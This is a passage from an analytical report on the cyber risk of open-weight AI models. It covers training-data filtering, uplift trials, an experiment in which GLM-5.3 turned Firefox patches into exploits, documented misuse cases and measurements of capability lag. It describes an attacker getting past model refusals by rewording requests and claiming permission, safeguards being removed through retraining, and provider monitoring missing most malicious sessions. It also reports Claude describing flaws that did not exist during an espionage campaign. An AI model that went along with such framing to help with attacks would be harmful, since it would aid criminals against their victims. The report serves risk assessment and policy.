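A developer can also try to limit the dangerous skills in the weights to begin with. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed data related to hacking and kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Its stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

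Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a blog summary of Moonshot's announcement, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, then removed both.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar build trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. In each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an exploit that could run arbitrary code. Moonshot has not published the test, but Constantin reports test scores for two other models.

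| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. The smallest number of tasks that would produce all four exactly is 21, though a multiple such as 42 or 63 would also fit. If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect of removing the data is two tasks, which could easily be chance, while the gap between Kimi K3 and its successor is ten tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance.

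The unfiltered build scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Raw scores understate the removal's effect somewhat, because differences shrink as scores approach 100%. In odds, which CAISI uses for its ability scale, the removal cancelled a little over a quarter of the gain. By either measure, the released model is far better at writing exploits than Kimi K3.

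The comparison is well designed because it includes an unfiltered build, which shows how K3.1 Pro would have scored if the data had not been removed. Few developers publish anything similar. K3.1 Pro scored so much higher than Kimi K3 that comparing only those two would have suggested that removing the data had failed completely. The unfiltered build is also relevant to Moonshot's aim, since by the company's own figures it would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, while the released model scored slightly below it.

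### How coding skill can replace the missing data

To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code it has never seen, predict what the program will do with unexpected input, run it, and work out from the error why the attempt failed. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug does the same things. Moonshot kept the coding tasks and used much more reinforcement learning than it had for Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro had plenty of practice at most of these skills. OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed time poorly and misused tools, which also suggests that exploitation relies largely on general skills.

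Security knowledge is hard to separate from programming knowledge. A repair to a program often shows what was wrong with it, and advice on writing safe code has to describe the mistakes to avoid. Filtering all of this out of the training data would probably make the model a worse programmer. An agent can also read a program's documentation during a task, so it may not need to have learned the details in training.

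Another possible reason for the removal's modest effect is that Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Removing data from the later stages would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned, and Kimi K3 could solve a third of the test. A model that had never seen security material might do much worse. Moonshot's figures are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the first one.

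It is also unclear how much the removal weakened the model at anything besides writing exploits. K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but AISI tested only the released version. The unfiltered build might have done better or about the same.

The largest unknown is how much capability the released model would regain if someone trained it on the kind of security material that was filtered out. Such material is widely available, and a group with enough skill and computing power could do this. The unfiltered build roughly indicates what they might achieve, since it is close to the model they would be trying to recreate. For a skilled attacker, the unfiltered build's 90.5% may therefore be a better estimate of the risk than the released model's 81.0%. Moonshot could get a better estimate with a test like OpenAI's, by retraining the filtered model on security tasks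 and measuring it again.

### How well safeguards survive modification

Researchers have tried to build refusals that are harder to remove, but the results so far are discouraging, partly because it is hard to tell whether a method has worked. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined several proposed methods and found that tests could easily make them look more durable than they were. A safeguard that resists the modifications its designers tried may fail against a slightly different one. An attacker can keep trying different approaches on a private copy, and the model's developer will never learn which one worked.

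Leaving knowledge out of training has worked better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without text about biological threats. These models resisted later retraining much better than models with other safeguards, but they could still use the missing information when someone included it in a request.

The result for gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related text in some of the training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. The two results are compatible, because half of a very large collection may still be enough to learn from. So a filter probably has to remove nearly everything on a subject before it makes much difference.

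That standard is hard to meet for hacking. A company can remove most writing about dangerous biological viruses from its training data and still sell a good general-purpose model, but a good programming assistant needs most of the writing about how software fails. If a filtered model can use information it is given, an agent that can search the web or read a program's source code may also be able to find what its training left out.

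AISI judged in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several used together could meaningfully reduce the risk. A model that refuses openly malicious requests and was trained less on writing exploits is likely to be less useful to someone with modest skills than a model with neither protection. A group able to retrain the model can remove the refusals and perhaps make up for the missing exploit training. If the group shares the retrained model, people with modest skills can use it too.

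## Whether real attackers gain from these models

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. If 10% of a group of students can break into a practice network unaided, and 40% can with a model's help, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A model can score well on the task itself and still provide little uplift. An expert who would have broken in anyway gains little except time. A beginner may gain nothing, because they cannot set the model up, do not know what to ask for, or do not notice when it is wrong.

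Agents make the distinction less sharp, because an agent's unaided score is a better guide to what a beginner could do with it. But the beginner still has to get the agent running, choose a target, and use whatever the agent steals.

### From a score to a victim

A high score leads to harm only if attackers have a reason to attack, access to the model, and enough skill to use it. They must also complete the parts of the attack that the model does not do, and defenders must fail to stop them.

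Open release makes the most obvious difference to access. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 makes hacking ability much cheaper and easier to get.

The same model, with the same benchmark score, can help one attacker much more than another, depending on what was holding each back. Suppose a criminal group spends 100 hours on each attack, 20 of them writing exploits. A model that wrote the exploits instantly would cut the work to 80 hours, so the group could carry out 25% more attacks in the same time. A group that could do everything except write exploits would go from no attacks of this kind to one for every 80 hours of work.

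Security researchers disagree about which of these groups is more typical. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* covers attacks on N-days, which are flaws that already have a published patch. Attackers must write an exploit, find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic argues that writing the exploit has been the step most limited by scarce expertise. Its Claude Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches.

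Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. Criminals can already buy access to networks that someone else has broken into, along with the tools and payment services they need. Saxe expects this economy to change because of agents that criminals run privately and that help with many tasks at once.

Both views may be right about different attacks. Working out an exploit from a newly released patch takes rare skill, but much ordinary crime relies on stolen passwords and old flaws. If Saxe is right about ordinary crime, tests on simulated networks are a better guide to the danger than tests of exploit writing.

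### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to measure uplift among people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

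Assigning people at random matters because those who choose to use AI may already be more motivated or skilled than those who do not. When the groups are random, a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

The challenges included three complete attack chains. Most differences in completion rates between participants with and without AI were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

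This result is not evidence that AI does not help. If 80 of the participants were novices, split evenly between the groups, and about half of them finished the easiest chain, the margin of error on the uplift would be about 22 points in either direction. An 18-point effect would matter a great deal but would not be distinguishable from chance. RAND would have needed about 200 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two noisy estimates.

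Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so their completion rates cannot show whether AI got people further than they would have got alone. Results for individual questions within the chains are more informative. Novices gained most on the opening questions, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage.

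AI also seemed to save time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences could also be due to chance. The comparison covers only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, the true gain in speed is larger than measured.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at some point, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages, so refusals slowed them down. An attacker would avoid this delay by using an open-weight model that rarely refuses hacking tasks, or one modified to stop refusing.

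All the models RAND names are closed and now old. By July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.6 is newer than any model in the trial. The trial therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a good open-weight model today, but measuring by how much would require repeating it.

### What makes attackers adopt a tool

Criminals may not be interested in a tool even if it works. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that evaluators had mostly ignored this. A risk assessment normally identifies what could go wrong, then estimates how often it will happen and how much damage it will do each time. A benchmark covers the first step and part of the second.

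On their account, attackers are likely to adopt an AI tool if it lowers their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, takes little skill to use, or helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new people it brings into crime.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as their main example. Language models write fluent, persuasive emails at almost no cost, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited these criminals. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that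 some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails would be of no use to such scammers.

The phishing figures are fairly crude evidence, because a count of attacks would not show whether the same number of emails fooled more people. Adoption may also have been slow, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. But the example shows how a real ability, which many studies had measured carefully, could have little visible effect.

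Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested leading models with 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask a chat assistant. The models answered most of them, with moderate accuracy, and the researchers judged the risk from this use to be moderate. None of the questions covered getting into a network or moving between machines.

That finding is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, a person had to read the assistant's answer, try it and work out what was wrong with it, whereas an agent can run the command and correct its own mistake. The criteria for adoption remain much more relevant. By those criteria, current agents are more worrying because they are cheap to run, can attack many victims at once and require less skill from the user.

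### Six versions of Firefox

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could attack software that millions of people were using. Mozilla publishes fixes to the Firefox browser's source code before it releases the version that contains them. It describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone who recognises one can work out what the flaw was and attack people who do not yet have the fix. Security researchers call the period between a fix's publication and users receiving it the patch gap.

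Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox and the information public on the day of its release. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model received a few simple tools and an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. After that it worked without help, choosing which flaws to use and how to combine them.

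GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Epoch allowed up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

One doubt about ExploitBench is that it leaves out most of a real browser's protections. Epoch's experiment addressed this by keeping Firefox's protections in place. In at least one attempt, those protections stopped GLM-5.3's initial exploit. The model diagnosed the failures, dropped approaches that did not work, and added further stages until the attack succeeded.

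The success rate of six out of six is less impressive than it looks because the successes were not independent. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied partly on the same unpublished flaw, which let the model get past Firefox's protections. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version, so the next six versions should be harder to attack.

The result also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, which built exploits from only 8 of 18 Firefox repairs (44%). An attacker needs only one usable repair for each version of the browser. A model that can exploit 44% of repairs has about a 90% chance of exploiting at least one of four awaiting release (1 − 0.56⁴), assuming its chances on each are independent.

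Epoch meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but it spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the browser's surroundings. Few unsophisticated hackers have that much money, or colleagues who could build such a set-up. A criminal might be able to skip some of this work. A first success would probably cost a criminal between $1,000 and $100,000, and later ones would cost much less.

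A real attacker would also have had to bring Firefox users to the web page before the fix reached them, then turn the stolen files or passwords into money without being caught. The six versions were current for about a week on average, so someone who took two days to build the exploit might have had five days to use it. These steps are not trivial, but criminals have long experience luring people to malicious pages, and building the exploit was the part that used to require an expert.

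Epoch spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none of them worked. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. But attacks using the same model and a similar budget did work against another browser, so what an attacker gains depends heavily on the target.

No provider's safeguards intervened at any point. Epoch had described the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could do just as easily.

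### Attacks that came to light

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic found the activity on its own service, closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

The group was already skilled and mainly gained speed and volume. According to Irregular's summary of the campaign, Claude helped to study targets, write exploits, plan movement through networks and handle data. People chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. They had to check the results because Claude sometimes described flaws that did not exist or misdescribed the data it had found.

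Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a single, much less skilled attacker, investigated by the security firm OALABS. He used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. His instructions were often vague, and the model filled in the rest by looking for exposed services, identifying likely flaws, writing exploits and collecting data. Investigators learned his name because he had edited his own CV on the server he was attacking from.

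This is hard to reconcile with RAND's trial, where novices with AI mostly failed at the harder attacks. The difference may be partly because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are newer than the models in the trial. The hacker could also choose his victims, so if he got stuck he could try another company, whereas a trial participant who got stuck on a challenge failed it. We know about him because he succeeded, and nobody counts the people who tried the same thing and failed. The case therefore shows that a weak attacker can do serious damage with a model's help, but not how often that happens.

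The providers' monitoring also did little to stop him. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he softened the wording and repeated that he had permission to test the systems. OALABS learned of the attacks from a copy of his working files that someone had found on a server he had compromised. The contrast with the espionage case suggests that a provider's ability to see misuse is valuable but unreliable.

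Uren thinks the same hacker could now get as much automation from an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6 running on his own computer. This is plausible because most of the hacker's work was routine, but nobody has tested it by repeating the attacks with such a model.

Investigators have also found malicious software that uses open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a program called LameHug that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands it got back on the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The following month, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that the ransomware was their own prototype, so it had no victims.

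LameHug was a real attack, but the model probably added little to it. The model's commands collected documents and information about the infected computer, and a competent programmer could have written them into the program in advance. An attacker's use of a model is therefore not evidence of uplift.

### What the absence of reports can show

Investigators can connect an attack to a model through the provider's records, the attacker's files, or traces left on the victim's computer. They used the provider's records in the Claude espionage case, an attacker's files in the case of the 14 companies, and the malicious program in the case of LameHug.

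If attackers run an open-weight model on their own server, no provider has records of its use. If they use it only to prepare the attack, the victim's computer may hold no trace of the model either, because an exploit written by GLM-5.3 may look the same as one written by a person or by Claude. The only other evidence is in the attacker's files, which investigators rarely get. A count of published cases will therefore make closed models look more widely misused than open ones, even if criminals use both equally.

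The calculation used earlier for GLM-5.2's refusals also shows that a lack of public reports is weak evidence that attackers aren't using a model. If each attack has a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model, there is a 60% chance that none of the first ten will be. That falls to 5% only after about 60 attacks, or about 300 if the chance of a link is 1%. Nobody knows the true chance of a link, but it must be especially low in the first weeks after a release, because investigations take time.

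A lack of reported attacks is better evidence about very large harms than about smaller ones. If attackers were shutting down hospitals and banks at an unusual rate, everyone would notice, even if no one could identify the model involved. A month without such a rise after a release is therefore some evidence against a prediction of immediate disaster, but almost none against a steady increase in ordinary break-ins.

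### The dispute over GLM-5.3

This difference is central to an argument about GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August 2026. A month later, Fasano and colleagues judged that the model's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They based this on their tests of the model and did not report any actual harm.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, took the opposite side in early October, in an argument he quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He argued that GLM-5.3 had about the same abilities as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April, yet after more than a month there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, security incidents would clearly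 have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He added that people who warned about open models had in effect made a prediction that events could prove false.

Anthropic and Lambert do not contradict each other on the narrow question, because Anthropic's evidence is about the capabilities available to criminals and Lambert's is about harm to victims. Criminals can have access to much greater capabilities without having used them yet, or without anyone knowing that they have.

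Whether the warnings have failed depends on the warning. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which wrote that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". A quiet September is evidence against a sudden disaster, but much weaker evidence against Anthropic's warning, because Anthropic gave no date and wrote only "could".

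What happened in September is also weak evidence of what would have happened in April. In the months between, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Criminals who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September were therefore attacking software that defenders had already begun to repair. The delay may be why September was quiet, so the quiet doesn't show that an earlier leak would have been harmless.

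Many disclosures of critical flaws followed in October, some of them in widely used software such as GitLab, where programmers store and share code. Some people called it "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that security incident responders were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

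On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive and turbulent period as the industry changes how it works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He cited Epoch's Firefox experiment as an example of how many things have to go right before an exploit does any harm.

It is not clear that October's events should have changed his view much. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, usually so the software's makers could fix it, and we would expect a wave of disclosures if defenders were using AI successfully. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Binance incident is also weak evidence because, as Lambert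 points out, hackers were stealing from the cryptocurrency industry long before these models existed.

But the disclosures also create a danger. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and Epoch showed that an openly available model can sometimes turn that information into a working attack in less than two days. The more flaws defenders repair at once, the more of them attackers can try to exploit before the updates reach users. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that software makers keep security repairs private until they are ready to release them, and then release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, which may still be too slow.

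To better judge who is right, researchers could first measure the time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. If open-weight models are helping attackers, this interval should have shortened after August, and more so for software that GLM-5.3 can exploit than for software it cannot. Firefox and Chrome would be a reasonable pair to compare, although closed models are also improving and could produce a similar pattern.

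Investigators could also record which models they find whenever they obtain an attacker's files, and publish the totals. If open-weight models appeared in a growing share of cases, that would show that criminals had adopted them. Aguirre and colleagues recommend something similar, a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity.

Neither of these would show what the attackers could have done without the models. To find out, someone would have to repeat RAND's trial with more people and current agents, assigning some participants an open-weight model, some a closed model with its safeguards on, and some no AI. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as serious harm and by what date they expect it, because "significantly increase" and "more or less fine" are both vague enough to fit almost any result.

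## How many months open models trail closed ones

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 nearly five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. GLM-5.3 built almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview. Researchers use the term "capability lag" for the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

Estimates for 2026 run from about two months to eight, largely because researchers measured different things.

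### Calculating the lag

To calculate a lag, researchers take an open-weight model's result on a test, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February, so it was four months behind. On AISI's simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it was nearly seven months behind. AISI therefore gives a range of four to seven months.

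The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither score had changed.

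If a better open model arrives every three months, and each is four months behind closed models at release, the lag climbs from four months to seven before dropping back to four. Two researchers could therefore report quite different figures from the same data. The lag at release matters most to defenders, because that is when attackers can first download a model with the new ability.

The lag is also ambiguous when closed models improve suddenly. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and 80 in April, and an open model released in August scores 55. Raschka counts back to the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open one. That is the April model, so the lag is four months, even though the open model scored 25 points lower. Counting back to the last closed model that the open one beat would give six months.

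Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting only public models leaves out Mythos Preview and could therefore shorten the measured lag.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro's four lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own benchmark results, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind closed models. On AISI's simulated networks, it did worse than the seven-month-old Sonnet 4.5, so it was at least seven months behind.

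Random error cannot explain a spread this wide. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, plus or minus 28 points, and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best closed models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, 28 points is about half a month of progress, while switching from DeepSeek's benchmarks to CAISI's changed the estimated lag by six months.

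DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. Two of those benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek would have found it hard to train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also found that the lag depends on the tests used. Across 17 benchmarks, it put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers of closed models can train for public tests too, but these figures suggest that open models gain more from such training.

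Developers' figures can also hide how many tokens a model used to get its score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot scored Kimi K3 at maximum effort, where it typically used many more tokens than the closed models did in similar tests.

### Estimates for hacking

The estimates for hacking alone agree somewhat more closely. Besides AISI and CAISI, two research groups have published figures. Barry compares models on Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on building exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Lyptus Research rates a model by its "time horizon", which is how long the tasks it can handle take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports the results, based on 291 tasks.

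| Estimate | Open-weight models | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Released January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated networks | At least 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
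| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 15 benchmarks | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | 4–5 |

AISI concluded in July that the gap had narrowed since 2025. That may well be true, but the evidence is weak. The old and new ranges overlap, and AISI never published the 2025 tests in detail. The new range is also based on two models, one of which fell at or beyond the upper end of that range on the simulated networks.

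In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. The lag is four months if counted to Kimi's announcement in October, and five if counted to the release of its weights. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June, but the lag should be counted from the earliest closed model that performed as well as Kimi. If Mythos Preview would have done so on the new networks in April, the lag to the release of Kimi's weights was seven months. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "broadly held".

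It is unclear whether open models trail closed ones by less in hacking than in other work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, where it performed similarly to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of the overall lag, however, are shorter than Barry's six to seven months for hacking. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025).

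The choice of tests probably accounts for much of this disagreement. CAISI's overall measure includes a private programming test on which GLM-5.2 did badly, while its hacking benchmarks are public. Epoch's hacking figure came after Mythos Preview, a much larger advance than usual in that field, whereas its overall figure was an average over the first months of the year. Open models can also lag well behind in skills far from hacking; Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

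### The same lag with a wider gap

Open models can fall further behind in ability even when their lag in months stays the same. Suppose the best closed models gain 40 points a month on CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. An open model six months behind then trails by 240 points, and the closed model's odds of success are about four times as high. If closed models start gaining 80 points a month and open models still match them six months later, the difference grows to 480 points, and the closed model's odds become about 16 times as high. On a task that the closed model solves half the time, the open model's success rate falls from 20% to 6%.

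In the summer of 2026, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article still described the results as consistent with AISI's range of four to seven months. Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3's lag was "less months than before, but the months are denser now".

Lyptus Research's figures show the same effect in hours. The time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long. If closed models had a time horizon of 3 hours, open models would have one of 1.5 hours. Two doublings later, the horizons would be 12 and 6 hours, and the difference would have grown from 1.5 hours to 6.

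Defenders can use the lag in months to estimate when an ability will become freely available. The difference in scores is a better guide to the advantage a defender with the best closed model has today over an attacker with the best open one.

An attacker may be able to make up some of that lag by using more tokens. With ten million tokens instead of two million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the lag. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker who gives one five times as many tokens as usual could outdo a closed model running on the usual number, though defenders can use more tokens too.

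### What defenders can do with the time

The lag helps only if defenders use the better closed models before the open ones catch up. Project Glasswing was set up for this purpose, and selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws. Fasano and colleagues describe the project as a head start that ended when similarly capable models arrived.

The 10,000 is a count of flaws found, and finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. Someone has to confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. The software's makers then have to release the fix, and users have to install it. If the lag is five months and a defender finds a flaw four months in, one month remains for these steps.

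The best evidence on the last part of this process is the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues, in which GLM-5.3 built attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. Firefox's makers release fixes unusually quickly, and browsers update themselves. A hospital or factory that has to test each update before installing it will usually take longer, while an attacker needs no more time to build the attack.

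Nearly five months was probably not enough to clear the backlog of vulnerabilities. At the end of October, two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert described an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities that would take a long time to level off. Some of these may have been new flaws that Glasswing's participants had not found, but defenders would still have had to fix them while an open model of similar skill was already available.

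The head start had begun to shrink much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step network attack in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, so defenders had a few weeks before ordinary customers could use a model of similar strength, though behind OpenAI's safeguards. It took a few months for a comparable open model to come out, whose use no company could supervise.

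The largest open models need expensive servers, so some attackers can't use them as soon as they are released. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. The finding was about general ability, but if hacking ability follows a similar pattern, people with only a home computer would get a given ability some months after people who can rent servers.

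### Testing the lag as a forecast

If the lag stays roughly constant, adding it to a closed model's release date gives a forecast of when an open model will match it. In June 2026, AISI warned that open models could soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. In July, AISI gave a more specific estimate of four to seven months. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so an open match would be expected between August and November, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's exploit-writing ability at the end of August. Mythos 5 followed in June, which gives a range of October to January, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November.

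AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that closed models had made that spring.

Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, which would have reached its level around November 2026. Open models trailing that trend by four to seven months would have reached it between March and June 2027. But GLM-5.3 was already close to that level in August 2026, at least in writing exploits, so open models must also have jumped ahead of their earlier trend.

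The forecast has succeeded only twice, and both successes depend on which skill is being compared. In Irregular's tests of whole attacks, GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models. Open models tend to match closed ones one skill at a time, so the forecast can be right about exploits and wrong about another skill.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that open-weight models are likely to match the present closed frontier in 2027, according to AISI's December post, which Martin quotes. That frontier includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run.

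An open model would match the models of early December between April and July 2027, going by AISI's range. Even a lag of ten months, the longest AISI measured in 2025, would put this in October. The forecast would prove too early only if the lag exceeded a year, so it is fairly safe. It is less useful for planning, because an organisation that aimed to be ready by the end of 2027 could be more than six months late. An open-weight model that completed the same network would be a clear sign that the forecast was coming true.

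### What could lengthen or shorten it

Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. Distillation would help explain why the lag is short but never zero, since a developer can copy a closed model's answers only after it gets access to that model.

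The Decoder suggests that distillation passes on hacking skill less well than other skills. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. This would explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on exploits. But the best closed models had just improved sharply at hacking, so any model a few months behind them would have shown a similar weakness, with or without distillation.

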